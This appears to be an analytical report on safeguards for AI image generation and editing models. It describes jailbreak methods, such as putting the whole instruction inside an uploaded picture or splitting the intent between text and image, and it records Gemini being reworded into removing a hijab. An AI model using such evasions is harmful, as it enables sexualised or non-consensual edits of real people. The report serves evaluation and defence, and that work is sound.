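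### Instructions that a prompt filter never receives

Newer editing models can follow instructions in the uploaded picture as well as in the text box, which is convenient for designers but also lets users make a request without typing it. A filter that reads only typed text can't detect an instruction that appears only in the picture. In *When the Prompt Becomes Visual*, Hou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested editing models this way, leaving the text box empty and putting the entire instruction inside the picture.

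Their benchmark, IESBench, has 1,054 such pictures in 15 risk categories, including tampering with evidence and copyright marks. Google's Nano Banana Pro accepted 80.9% of the requests, OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 accepted 70.3%, ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 accepted 94.1%, and the online version of Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Edit accepted 97.5%. Some of the accepted requests produced a botched or mild edit, so Hou and colleagues also had another model, Gemini 3 Pro, pick out the valid edits that were highly harmful. By that stricter measure, the rates were 70.6% for Nano Banana Pro and 52.0% for GPT Image 1.5.

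Hou and colleagues compared instructions in the picture with typed ones on about a fifth of the benchmark to find out how much hiding the instruction contributed to the services' failures.

| Service | Accepted: typed | Accepted: in the picture | Highly harmful edit: typed | Highly harmful edit: in the picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 1.5 | 46.8% | 71.7% | 42.0% | 54.1% |
| Nano Banana Pro | 48.8% | 84.4% | 44.9% | 71.2% |
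| Qwen-Image-Edit | 88.8% | 96.1% | 72.2% | 71.7% |
| Seedream 4.5 | 93.2% | 93.7% | 86.3% | 84.9% |

Moving the instruction from the typed prompt into the picture raised the share of highly harmful edits by 12 percentage points on GPT Image 1.5 and by 26 on Nano Banana Pro. That increase is the best measure of evasion here, because the 42% to 45% of attempts that succeeded with typed instructions needed no evasion. Qwen-Image-Edit and Seedream 4.5 refused so few typed instructions that an attacker had almost nothing to gain by hiding them.

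Those two models also sometimes misread instructions in pictures, which made the resulting edits less harmful. This protection will shrink as models get better at reading pictures, unless the checks improve too.

Operators can screen uploads before editing starts, extract any text in them, and pass it to the prompt filter along with the typed prompt. This blocks the simplest route, but images can also give instructions without words. A more complete check uses a model that sees all the inputs to work out what the edit would do, then compares that edit with the policy.

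Hou and colleagues tried a version of this on the open release of Qwen-Image-Edit, which has no safeguards. They had the model first assess whether the edited picture would be safe, appropriate and legal, which took little extra computation because it used the picture and text the model had already processed. The share of requests accepted fell from 100% to 66.9%, and highly harmful edits fell from 90.3% to 61.7%, though both rates are still high. Acceptance ranged from 8% to 100% depending on the category. The method was weakest against fabricated or misleading content, which a model can recognise only if it knows enough about the world.

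In a separate test that mixed attacks with harmless requests, the same method recognised 75% of the attacks. When the model had to give a verdict without reasoning first, it caught about half, which is close to guessing. A model that sees both inputs evidently also needs to work out what they mean together.

Ye, Fan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *When the Editing Intent Is Split* (October 2026). They divided harmful requests between the text and the picture so that neither part was complete on its own, and GPT Image 2 accepted 68.28% of the 766 requests. Their proposed defence reconstructs the whole edit (what it would change, how, and into what) before judging it. They report that this substantially improved detection of such requests.

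Neither study tested the joint check in OpenAI's more recent ChatGPT Images 2.5. Even a detector that interpreted every edit correctly could not tell whether the person in the photograph had consented. A woman who wants to see herself in a different swimsuit and a stranger who has copied her photograph can submit identical requests, so a service that can't establish consent must either refuse both or allow both.

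### Tools with no filter to evade

Much of the abuse of editing tools involves no evasion because there are no safeguards to evade. Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing open AI models, also hosts "Spaces", free demonstrations that run in a web browser. In July 2026 the watchdog AI Forensics published an audit of these Spaces, *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026). The researchers identified the nine models behind the most prominent image-editing Spaces. They gave each model one simple request to undress a woman in an AI-generated picture, and seven complied.

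One request and one picture per model are too few to measure how often each would comply, but a single success shows that a tool has no effective safeguard against the most obvious misuse. A second part of the audit helps explain the result. Bouchaud and Semenzin collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces for each of 14 generative tasks and had a language model read the source code of those that produce images or video. Only 3% showed any evidence of checking the output, and none checked the prompt or the uploaded picture, so an attacker wouldn't need to evade a filter on the other 97%. The few with an output check mostly used Stable Diffusion's, which U3-Attack beat in 60 of 61 cases.

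People do use image editing tools to sexualise the people in uploaded pictures. Bouchaud and Semenzin set up their own editing Spaces, which returned an error message instead of a picture. They did not advertise the Spaces for sexual use. In a week they received 1,081 distinct requests in 33 languages. A vision-language model classified 73% of these as sexual, and 83% of the sexual requests, or about three in five of all requests, sought to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the uploaded picture. Women were the targets in 95% of those cases. Of the sexual requests, 6.7% targeted a minor. Only 3.6% of all requests involved a recognisable public figure.

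These proportions describe free, unmoderated tools, which probably attract people whom stricter services have turned away, so they can't be applied to ChatGPT or Gemini. The researchers also could not tell how many of the people in the pictures were real. Few of these users had any reason to disguise what they wanted. Still, if most requests to a tool like this are plain, even a modest filter would stop many of them.

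Officials responded within days. In a letter to Hugging Face, the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) cited the findings and asked what the company was doing to prevent exploitation. Loupia (2026) reported in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* that France's High Commissioner for Children had referred the matter to the European Commission, the police reporting platform Pharos and the media regulator Arcom. In June, the European Parliament had already approved a ban on AI systems that are designed to make intimate images of people without their consent or that lack reasonable safeguards against making them. When Bouchaud and Semenzin wrote, the ban was due to take effect on 2 December 2026 but still needed formal adoption by the Council of the EU.

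A platform can look for unguarded tools itself. In an update on 5 August, AI Forensics described a prototype that automatically tests whether a Hugging Face Space can produce such images, and it had already found some that could. Hugging Face's policy forbids this content, but enforcement was lacking.

### Edits that the rules allow

In other cases the filters work as intended, but the policy behind them has a gap. *AI Chatbots Strip Muslim Women's Hijabs When Asked* (Tech Times UK, 2026) describes tests in October 2026 in which the Guardian asked several chatbots to edit AI-generated portraits of women. ChatGPT and Grok both removed a woman's hijab on request but refused to remove a dress. The Guardian ran the tests after a French member of parliament shared a picture of a real Muslim woman that someone had edited to remove her hijab and long dress. Nobody has established which software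 produced that picture.

ChatGPT explained that removing a dress would expose the body, while removing a hijab changes a head covering. Grok described removing the hijab as a fairly simple change of clothing and hair. A chatbot's account of its own refusal is not reliable evidence of the rule that produced it, but both answers fit a policy that defines the harm as nudity. Under such a policy the hijab edit breaks no rule, so a more accurate classifier would still allow it. For a woman who wears a hijab in public, the edited picture may still be a serious violation. Grok also offered to change the dress to underwear instead, although X had announced in January that it would stop the @Grok account from putting real people into revealing clothing. The portrait in the test was synthetic, so that restriction may not have applied.

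Differences in policy probably account for some of the benchmark results too. In *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, GPT allowed 70.4% of edits to unsafe political pictures, while Gemini allowed 34.8%. GPT Image 1.5 accepted 95.7% of Hou and colleagues' requests to tamper with copyright marks, and Nano Banana Pro accepted 41.3%. In the tests by Ye and colleagues, GPT Image 2's acceptance rate ranged from 2% to 100% across risk categories. When the same technique nearly always fails in one category and always works in another, the operator most likely guards the second much less closely. An average over all categories therefore counts requests the operator barely guards against along with true evasions.

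Google's Gemini was the only system in the Guardian's test whose rules the testers clearly evaded. It first refused to remove the woman's hijab, on the grounds that it could not alter real people's appearance without their permission. After the testers reworded the request, it produced a new picture of her without it.

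## How far can the reported attack success rates be trusted?

On SDXL, MMA-Diffusion's altered prompts succeeded 74% of the time in the test by Yang and colleagues and 5% of the time in the test by Jin and colleagues. Both figures could be correct, because the tests differed. Yang and colleagues allowed four pictures per prompt and used no image checker. Jin and colleagues started from a broader set of requests, used a language model to filter the prompts and MHSC to check the pictures, and had GPT-4o judge what got through. A success rate depends on the attack, the system and the scoring rules, and the scoring rules alone can change it by tens of percentage points.

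### What counts as a success

An attack's reported success rate rises with the number of tries it is allowed per request. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a claim that one attack on language models succeeded 89% of the time and its rival 31%. The first attack could use the best of 392 responses to each request, while the second got only one. Even a request with a 1% chance of success per response would succeed at least once in 392 independent responses 98% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁹²).

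Chouldechova and colleagues also put unaltered requests to one model 50 times each, and 83% succeeded at least once. The best of 17 purpose-built attacks had scored 88% on the same model in an earlier study, though with a different judge. Tests of image attacks that count the best of several pictures need the same control, in which unaltered prompts get as many tries as the attack. Without it, nobody can tell how much of the score comes from the attack and how much from repetition.

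Some studies count an attack as successful once it passes the filter. *Perception-guided Jailbreak against Text-to-Image Models* (2024) defines its success rate this way and reports separately how well the picture matches the request. Jin and colleagues later ran this attack on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 400 prompts, and their results give four different rates:

| What counts as a success | Cases | Rate |
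|---|---|---|
| Passed both checks | 207 of 400 | 51.75% |
| Passed both checks, and GPT-4o judged the picture harmful | 23 of 400 | 5.75% |
| As above, and people confirmed the harm | 22 of 400 | 5.50% |
| Harmful pictures among those that passed both checks | 23 of 207 | 11% |

In most of the 207 cases, the rewording seems to have removed the harm along with the suspicious words, and letting through a prompt for a harmless picture isn't a filter failure.

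The last row differs from the second only in its denominator. The choice of denominator also affects the results for commercial services. On Leonardo.Ai, Yang and colleagues got explicit pictures from 59% of the adult prompts that passed the filter, but from only 38% of all the adult prompts they tried. The 59% figure excludes the prompts that the filter blocked, so it can't measure the protection that the whole system gives.

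A picture can also be harmful without being what the attacker asked for. Jin and colleagues require a successful jailbreak to match the original request, but their formula for the success rate omits this condition, so it can't explain why their rates are so low. The two filters are the more likely reason. Matching matters more when the harm is in text inside the picture, as in *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026), where GPT-4o reads the text and the attack counts as successful only if the text serves the original purpose.

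### How much the grader matters

Yang and colleagues had three automatic judges grade the pictures that Stable Diffusion 1.5 made from the same 1,000 altered prompts:

| Judge | One picture per prompt | At least one of four |
|---|---|---|
| MHSC | 75.1% | 84.8% |
| Q16 | 73.2% | 84.9% |
| Stable Diffusion's checker | 54.2% | 80.4% |

The choice of judge changed the success rate by 21 percentage points when each prompt produced one picture. The gap was less than five points with four pictures per prompt, because a judge that flags fewer pictures had three more chances to flag one.

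A different grader can also change which defence looks best. *Dynamic Defense Profiling Enables Cognitive Jailbreak of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) tested one attack against four filters and two forms of concept erasure, then regraded the results with a second detector. The attack's success rate fell from 100% to 84% against an image classifier, but rose from 80% to 86% against a text classifier. The text classifier was therefore the strongest of the four filters according to the first detector and, by two points, the weakest according to the second. Both forms of concept erasure did better than every filter under either detector, so the paper's description of the trends as consistent is fair for concept erasure, but not for the order of the filters.

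Graders can be chosen by how well they match human labels, but the result depends on the images. For *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, two people labelled 400 generated images. Stable Diffusion's checker matched their labels on 59.0% of the images, MHSC on 73.5%, and the Moderation API, apparently OpenAI's, on 89.2%. But OpenAI's moderation model flagged only 4% of the 5,439 images in Jin and colleagues' test, all of which people had labelled unsafe. This is probably partly because Jin and colleagues counted political and misleading images as unsafe, and OpenAI's model has no image category for those. The missing categories seem unlikely to explain the whole difference, so a grader that did well in one study needs to be checked again in the next.

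Chouldechova and colleagues show how a grader's errors affect the result:

measured rate = catch rate × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

Suppose attacks truly succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the grader correctly judges 80% of the outputs from each. On the first system, it identifies 76% of the successes and wrongly flags 16% of the failures, which gives a measured success rate of 46%. On the second, it identifies 90% of the successes and wrongly flags 30% of the failures, which gives a measured rate of 60%. The second system looks 14 points worse even though both are equally vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the grader's errors separately for each system and each attack.

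A generator can also look safe because it draws badly. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large produced damaged pictures, such as meaningless patches or stray lettering, for 80% of a set of unsafe prompts, and the grader classed nearly all of these pictures as safe. The model also produced damaged pictures for 75.5% of harmless versions of the same prompts, so safety training was not the main cause of the damage.

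### When the defence grades itself

Suppose Stable Diffusion's checker guards a system, and the researchers also use it to decide whether a picture is explicit. An attack then counts as a success only if the checker both passes and flags the same picture. That is impossible, so the success rate would be zero however good the attack was.

Researchers can avoid the contradiction by having the checker flag pictures without blocking them, then counting the flagged ones, as Yang and colleagues did when testing altered prompts alone. But this measures what the generator will draw, not what would reach a user. Counting every picture that passes the checker would instead include harmless ones.

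A reported success rate is more trustworthy when the tool that grades the pictures is separate from the one that blocks them. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* used one detector to block pictures and the Moderation API to judge the rest. For Bagel, an open model, turning on the detector cut the average share of unsafe pictures on one set of prompts from 47% to 27%. The 27% is an estimate of what the detector missed.

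The grader should also work differently from the defence. According to Qu and colleagues, Q16, MHSC and Stable Diffusion's checker all rely on CLIP. If a study uses one of them as the defence and another as the grader, an image that exploits a weakness in CLIP may get past both, and the study will record a successful attack as a failure.

Human judges don't share CLIP's weaknesses, but they are slow and expensive, so researchers usually have them check only a sample of an automatic grader's verdicts. In *Reading Between the Pixels*, GPT-4o's verdicts matched the majority vote of three volunteers 92.5% of the time. The paper also reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.85, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. That chance agreement must have been about 50%, since (0.925 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.85.

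Human judgments are also biased. *Just a strange pic* (2025) found that image quality, distortions and mismatch with the prompt influenced whether people considered a picture safe. Asking raters separately whether a picture is harmful and whether it matches the prompt should at least make these biases easier to detect.

### What JailbreakDiffBench found

Jin and colleagues built JailbreakDiffBench, presented at the computer vision conference ICCV in 2025, so that researchers could test filters and attacks on the same human-labelled data. Five annotators labelled each prompt or picture by majority vote and discussed cases without a majority until they agreed.

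The annotators relabelled 8,797 prompts that earlier researchers had collected as harmful, and judged 37% of them safe or irrelevant to image generation. In I2P, the share was 36%, and another 35% raised only copyright concerns. Of the 500 prompts from 4chan, 371 were safe or irrelevant. Their text is abusive, but abusive text doesn't necessarily describe a harmful image. A filter may be right to pass many of these prompts, which casts doubt on the miss rates that earlier studies calculated from them.

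To test image checkers as well as prompt filters, Jin and colleagues added 5,439 unsafe and 6,000 harmless pictures from ten generators. Three of the tools took both tests:

| Tool | Violating prompts caught | Harmless prompts blocked | Unsafe pictures caught | Harmless pictures blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 54.8% | 86.4% | 2.9% |
| OpenAI's moderation model | 43.8% | 0.1% | 4.0% | 0.3% |
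| Microsoft Azure's moderation services | 32.4% | 0.2% | 21.4% | 0.1% |

GPT-4o was the best image checker in the comparison but would have been unusable as a prompt filter because it blocked more than half of the harmless prompts. Adding examples to its instructions cut that to 29%, and it still caught 87% of violating prompts. With examples, the smaller GPT-4o-mini did better, catching 77% of violating prompts and blocking 7% of harmless ones.

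The image comparison favours GPT-4o over the older checkers, because only GPT-4o had instructions containing nearly the same definitions of unsafe content that the annotators used. MHSC caught 54% of the unsafe pictures and Q16 caught 41%, compared with 78% and 73% in the original MHSC test. In the prompt tests, Llama Guard 3, a safety model from Meta, flagged none of the 15,750 prompts, which suggests a problem with the set-up.

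Jin and colleagues then ran five attacks on seven generators. GPT-4o-mini filtered the prompts, MHSC checked the pictures and GPT-4o graded the results. The table gives the lowest and highest rates across the generators, each out of 400 prompts:

| Attack | Passed both checks | Passed and judged harmful | Also confirmed by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| DACA | 54.0–58.5% | 4.75–8.25% | 4.25–8.0% |
| Perception-guided Jailbreak | 49.75–52.25% | 1.75–6.0% | 1.25–5.5% |
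| SneakyPrompt | 6.75–8.25% | 6.75–8.25% | 6.25–8.25% |
| MMA-Diffusion, text half only | 4.25–5.25% | 4.25–5.25% | 4.0–5.0% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 0.5–0.75% | 0.5–0.75% | 0–0.5% |

No attack succeeded on more than 33 of the 400 prompts (8.25%). This is good evidence that a capable prompt filter combined with even a mediocre image checker stops most of these attacks in the form tested. But Jin and colleagues left out the half of MMA-Diffusion that alters the uploaded picture, so their results aren't evidence about joint attacks.

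The human check is weaker than the close match between the last two columns suggests. People's verdicts count only for pictures that GPT-4o had already judged harmful, so they can lower the success rate but can't raise it by adding harmful pictures that GPT-4o missed. This matters most for DACA and Perception-guided Jailbreak. For each generator, GPT-4o judged as harmless about 170 to 220 of the pictures that these attacks got past both safety checks.

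For the other three attacks, the first two columns are identical on every generator. Taken literally, this means that GPT-4o found harm in every picture that passed the checks, 33 out of 33 in some cases. That would be surprising, because it found harm in at most 15% of the pictures that passed for the other two attacks. Jin and colleagues may have counted passes differently for these three attacks, so comparisons between attacks in the first column are unreliable.

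### Reading the figures for ChatGPT Images 2.5

Companies publish success rates too. OpenAI tested two models behind ChatGPT Images 2.5, called Sunburst and Flare, and their predecessor, Images 2.0, on a fixed set of prompts written to produce violating pictures. The last row of this table is calculated from the two above it:

| Outcome | Sunburst | Flare | Images 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe picture | 77.0% | 79.4% | 75.2% |
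| Blocked | 21.9% | 19.2% | 23.1% |
| Violating picture shown | 1.09% | 1.41% | 1.64% |
| Shown, as a share of blocked and shown | 4.7% | 6.8% | 6.6% |

On at least three-quarters of the prompts, the system produced something acceptable without blocking anything. The last row excludes those prompts, so it is closer to a miss rate for the filter stack. For Sunburst, it ranges from zero for extremism to 22% for the category covering violent and nonviolent wrongdoing, with sexual content at 0.6%. This variation is not visible in the overall 1.09%.

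Sunburst's rate of violating pictures is a third lower than that of the older Images 2.0, but the difference isn't statistically significant. OpenAI used an exact McNemar test, which suits cases where two systems receive the same prompts. The test counts only the prompts on which one system showed a violating picture and the other didn't. If the systems were equally safe, either would be equally likely to be the one that showed it. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the one observed.

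The fourfold difference in success rates for sexual content, 0.52% for Sunburst and 2.07% for Images 2.0, appears to rest on too few successful attacks to be statistically significant. All the percentages in that category fit a set of 193 prompts, which would mean one success against Sunburst and four against Images 2.0. If Sunburst's failure was on one of the same four prompts, the systems differed on three prompts, all in Sunburst's favour, and p = 2 × (1/2)³ = 0.25. If it was on a different prompt, the split was four to one and p = 0.375. Both values are well above the usual threshold of 0.05. Even if Sunburst had blocked every attack, the difference wouldn't have been significant, because that requires at least six differing prompts, all favouring the same system (2 × (1/2)⁶ = 0.03).

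There were so few failures that the test could easily have missed a real improvement, so the lack of a significant difference doesn't mean that the systems are equally safe. OpenAI did find significant differences in how often the models produced safe pictures. Overall, both new models did so more often than Images 2.0 and needed fewer blocks. But OpenAI made 60 comparisons without adjusting for their number, and about three would pass the threshold by chance even if nothing had changed. Twelve passed, so some of the changes are probably real.

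The share of violating pictures in normal traffic should be far lower than these rates, because OpenAI chose the prompts to be difficult and most users don't write prompts like these.

The rates also don't measure how often a persistent attacker would succeed. If each attempt had an independent 1.09% chance of success, an attacker would have a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. Real attempts aren't independent. OpenAI suspends some accounts for repeated misuse, but an attacker can also learn from each refusal, which a test with a fixed list of prompts doesn't capture. OpenAI also warns that its automatic labels may contain errors. With so few violating pictures, a handful of wrong labels could change the comparison.

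### What researchers cannot test or publish

Sexual images are among the most important to test and the hardest to test responsibly. Yang and colleagues used synthetic people and blurred the images they published. Jin and colleagues warned their annotators about the material, obtained their consent and offered mental health support.

Synthetic subjects are the right choice, but they leave some doubt about whether the success rates hold for real photographs. Qu and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion's checker performs differently on real and generated pictures. A service may also apply stricter rules to real people, which a test with invented faces might not trigger.

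Yang and colleagues left out or generalised some details of their attack to limit misuse. When researchers also withhold the pictures, nobody else can regrade them, which matters because the choice of grader can change the result by 20 points. Releasing everything would help attackers, and developers could train their filters on the published prompts and raise their scores without improving much else. A compromise is to publish each grader's verdict on every picture but not the pictures. Chouldechova and colleagues note that later researchers often can't correct flawed comparisons unless the original study kept such detailed records.

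For sexual images of children, the law prevents most testing. In the UK it is illegal to make or possess such images, including AI-generated ones, according to a factsheet on the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). A tester who got past a filter would therefore have committed a crime. The government acknowledged in an earlier paper that, as a result, developers cannot tell when their safeguards fail. OpenAI runs extra evaluations for content involving minors, but the published results for Images 2.5 do not include separate figures for that content.

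The United States is similar. Riana Pfefferkorn, a legal researcher at Stanford, told Tech Policy Press that testers work "with one hand tied behind their backs". Arkansas exempts adversarial testing from its own law, but stricter federal law still applies. Pfefferkorn wants Congress to protect responsible testing. According to Newser, she compares the situation to computer security, where the Justice Department moved to protect good-faith researchers only in 2022, after major Russian hacks.

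Researchers, as well as companies, may face legal risk for providing a generative model, according to *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (Wölfel, Valerius and Herbold, 2026). *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) calls on AI companies to promise legal protection for good-faith independent research, but companies can't waive criminal law.

The UK's 2026 Act lets ministers authorise organisations to possess image generators built to produce child abuse images, for purposes such as testing. The planned defence also covers tests involving extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent, according to *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025). It protects only those ministers authorise, so an independent researcher checking a company's figures will still need permission.

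## What does a second filter catch, and what does it cost?

Adding a prompt filter to the image checker barely hindered MMA-Diffusion, whose developers had tailored their prompts to evade that filter. When requests aren't tailored this way, how much a second filter helps depends on how often both filters miss the same ones. A second filter also blocks some people's acceptable requests.

### How misses combine

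Suppose filter A misses a share a of violating cases and filter B misses a share b. A violating case gets through the stack only if both filters miss it, so

share missed by both = a × (B's miss rate on the cases that A missed)

Filter B's miss rate on the cases that filter A missed may differ from b, its miss rate on all violating cases, because A's misses are not a random sample of those cases. If the two rates are equal, the filters fail independently and together miss a share ab of violating cases, where a is A's miss rate. Two filters that each miss 20% would then let 4% through.

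The individual miss rates, a and b, only set bounds on the combined miss rate. In the worst case, the weaker filter misses everything the better one misses, so the combined rate equals the better filter's rate. In the best case, the misses overlap as little as possible, and the combined rate is 0 if a + b is at most 1, or a + b − 1 otherwise. Two filters that each miss 20% could therefore miss anywhere from 0% to 20% together, and an operator has to run both on the same cases to find the actual rate.

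Filters often miss the same cases because some cases are harder than others. This can happen even when the filters share no code or training data. Suppose half of all violating requests are blatant and half are veiled, and each of two filters misses 2% of the blatant ones and 38% of the veiled ones. Each filter then misses 20% overall. Even if their errors are independent within each half, both miss 0.04% of the blatant requests and 14.4% of the veiled ones. That averages 7.2%, nearly twice the 4% expected if their errors were independent overall.

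If each filter has some chance of missing each case, and the two filters' errors on any one case are unrelated, then

share missed by both = ab + covariance of the two chances

The covariance is positive when the cases that are hard for A tend to be hard for B, and negative when they tend to be easy for B. Filters that cover different content can have a negative covariance. Suppose one checker catches 80% of sexual pictures and no violent ones, another does the reverse, and violations are split equally between the two kinds. Each checker alone misses 60% of violations. If their misses were independent, 36% of violations would get past both, but only 20% do.

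### What OpenAI's two layers caught

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) gives enough detail to apply this arithmetic to a commercial service. OpenAI wrote 3,112 prompts meant to produce pictures that break its rules, and the generator's standard mode made a picture from each. A grading model judged each picture ten times, and by consensus 685 pictures broke the rules. OpenAI then checked whether each safety layer would have caught those 685 cases. The prompt layer judged the request, and the image layer judged the finished picture.

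| | Prompt layer caught | Prompt layer missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image layer caught | 469 | 129 | 598 |
| Image layer missed | 60 | 27 | 87 |
| Total | 529 | 156 | 685 |

The 469 and 129 come from subtracting figures that OpenAI reports. The image layer alone would have let 87 violating pictures through. Adding the prompt layer as a second filter reduced that number to 27, about a third as many.

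If the layers had failed independently, both would have missed about 20 pictures (685 × 87/685 × 156/685). This figure and the other independence figures below are calculated here from OpenAI's counts. The actual number was higher because the prompt layer caught 77% of all the violating cases but only 69% of those that the image layer had missed. If it had caught 77% of those too, it would have reduced the number of missed pictures more than fourfold compared with the image layer alone.

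The gap between 27 and 20 could be partly chance. A chi-squared test, which checks whether two outcomes are related, gives a p-value of about 0.05, right at the usual threshold. Grading errors could also explain the gap. If the grader wrongly labels an acceptable picture as violating, both layers will probably let it through, so it counts as a joint miss. If ten of the 27 were such errors, only 17 would be real joint misses, almost exactly what independence predicts for the remaining cases.

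Errors in the other direction would hide some of the overlap, because a violating picture that the grader and both layers fail to recognise never enters the 685 and so isn't counted as a miss. OpenAI's image layer and its grader are both models that reason about the company's policies, so they may well miss some of the same violations.

The size of the benefit also depends on which filter is added second. Adding the prompt layer to the image layer cuts the misses from 87 to 27, while adding the image layer to the prompt layer cuts them from 156 to 27. Although the final number of misses is the same, a prompt filter that runs first can avoid generating an image, even one that the image checker would have blocked. Either layer alone would have stopped 469 of the 685.

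OpenAI fixed these prompts in advance, so the results don't cover an attacker who revises a request to get past both layers.

### A weaker second filter in thinking mode

OpenAI also tested Images 2.0 in thinking mode, where the model reasons about the request and can search the web before it draws. This mode made so few violating pictures that OpenAI ran the prompts again to collect enough of them. In all, it made 6,944 pictures, 464 of them violating.

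| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Violating pictures | 685 | 464 |
| Image layer missed | 87 (12.7%) | 107 (23.1%) |
| Prompt layer missed | 156 (22.8%) | 242 (52.2%) |
| Both missed | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
| Both would miss if independent | 20 | 56 |
| Prompt layer's catch rate on the image layer's misses | 69% | 46% |
| Reduction in leakage from adding the prompt layer | 3.2-fold | 1.8-fold |

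The prompt filter helped less in thinking mode than in standard mode, even though it and the image layer failed almost independently in thinking mode. It caught only 222 of the 464 cases (48%), so even perfect independence wouldn't have let it halve the leakage. In standard mode, it overlapped more with the image layer but was strong enough to reduce leakage more. Operators who choose a second filter only because it differs from the first can end up with less protection than a stronger, partly overlapping filter would give them.

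The thinking-mode figures are less certain than they would be with 464 independent cases, because many of the pictures came from repeated prompts, which the prompt layer probably classified the same way each time.

In thinking mode, 6.7% of the pictures were violating, compared with 22.0% in standard mode, but both layers caught a smaller share of the violations. This is possibly because OpenAI trained the thinking model to turn many harmful requests into safe pictures. If the model did this mostly for obviously harmful requests, the remaining violations would also be harder for the filters to recognise.

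A filter can therefore miss a larger share of violations without making the whole system less safe. Measured against all the pictures made in each test, the leakage was 0.9% in standard mode and 0.8% in thinking mode. (In OpenAI's later test of Images 2.5, the older Images 2.0 showed a violating picture on 1.64% of prompts, so even the overall rate varies with the test.)

OpenAI doesn't break these layer results down by content type. The two layers could be nearly independent on average and still miss the same cases in one category, such as fabricated political images, if they shared fewer misses than independence predicts in other categories.

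### How false blocks add up

A violating request gets through only if every filter misses it, but an acceptable request fails if any one filter blocks it. If filter A wrongly blocks a share f of acceptable requests, filter B wrongly blocks a share g, and their mistakes are independent, then

share wrongly blocked = f + g − fg

When both rates are small, the combined rate is nearly their sum. Two filters that each block 1% of acceptable requests together block 1.99% if their mistakes are independent. The actual rate can be as low as the larger of f and g if the filters wrongly block the same requests, or as high as f + g if their mistakes never overlap. The ideal second filter would therefore catch the violating requests that the first one misses and wrongly block only requests that the first one already blocks.

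Real filters can make the trade a steep one. The table combines the three prompt filters that Kim and colleagues tested, on the assumption that they fail independently:

| Prompt filters in use | Harmful prompts missed | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's service alone | 70% | 0.2% |
| LatentGuard alone | 63% | 4% |
| NSFW-T alone | 28% | 16% |
| OpenAI's service and LatentGuard | 44% | 4% |
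| OpenAI's service and NSFW-T | 20% | 16% |
| All three | 12% | 20% |

A service that used all three would refuse a fifth of harmless requests and still let through about one harmful prompt in eight. The real miss rates would probably be higher, since all three filters check the same text and are likely to miss some of the same prompts.

### When violations are rare

Because most people who use an image generator want nothing forbidden, even a false-block rate of 1% or 2% can block many acceptable requests. A hypothetical service receives a million requests, 1,000 of which are violations. Its first filter misses 10% of the violations and wrongly blocks 1% of acceptable requests. Its second filter catches 70% of the violations that the first missed, close to the rate for OpenAI's prompt layer in standard mode, and wrongly blocks 1% of the acceptable requests that the first let through.

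| | First filter | Added by the second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations stopped | 900 | 70 | 970 |
| Acceptable requests blocked | 9,990 | 9,890 | 19,880 |
| Acceptable requests blocked per violation stopped | 11 | 141 | 20 |

The second filter cuts missed violations from 100 to 30, but it also nearly doubles the number of acceptable requests blocked. With both filters on, about 95% of blocked requests are acceptable.

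The two filters have the same false-block rate, but each extra violation stopped by the second costs almost 13 times as many false blocks. By the time the second filter acts, few violations are left to catch, while nearly all the acceptable requests are still there to block by mistake. To a close approximation,

false blocks per extra violation stopped = (g × acceptable requests) / (a × c × violating requests)

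Here g is the second filter's false-block rate on what the first filter lets through, a is the first filter's miss rate, and c is the second filter's catch rate on those misses. Because a is in the denominator, the less the first filter misses, the more false blocks the second makes per catch. In the example, lowering the second filter's false-block rate from 1% to 0.1% would reduce false blocks per catch from 141 to 14.

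Whether 141 is too many depends on the harm prevented. A service might reasonably accept that many to stop a sexual image of a child, but accepting that many to stop a picture of a trademarked cartoon character would be absurd. The operator should also compare the second filter with a stricter threshold on the first. The second filter is a poor choice if tightening the first would catch the same 70 violations with only 5,000 extra false blocks.

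The share of requests that are violating matters just as much. In a benchmark where half are, about 98% of the requests the same two filters blocked would be violating, compared with less than 5% in ordinary use at the invented service. A tool that mostly attracts abusers is closer to the benchmark. On the unmoderated editing pages that AI Forensics set up, about three in five requests were attempts to sexualise the person in the picture, so even a fairly crude filter there would have blocked more abusers than innocent users.

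At a large service, even a low rate of wrongful blocks affects many requests. People create 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). If the company received that many acceptable requests and blocked one in 1,000, it would wrongly refuse about 4 million a week.

### A better filter can cut both costs

Many of a filter's alarms can be false. OpenAI built a new detector for child sexual abuse images with help from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. In a test on images that users had uploaded, OpenAI estimated that the new detector would flag 48% fewer images than the existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026).

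If the new tool finds the same abusive images with 52 flags for every 100 the old tool raised, at most about 52 of those 100 can have been correct, so nearly half of the old flags, and possibly many more, were false alarms. The new tool avoided many of them without missing noticeably more abuse, which an operator can't do just by changing a threshold.

Companies that tried the new tool early had varied results. At fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of the tool's high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse images. At invideo AI, one flagged case in four led to a ban. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since only the first is limited to high-confidence flags and a reviewer might confirm a problem without banning the user. If the share of abusive uploads also differs between companies, the same detector's flags will be correct more often where abuse is more common.

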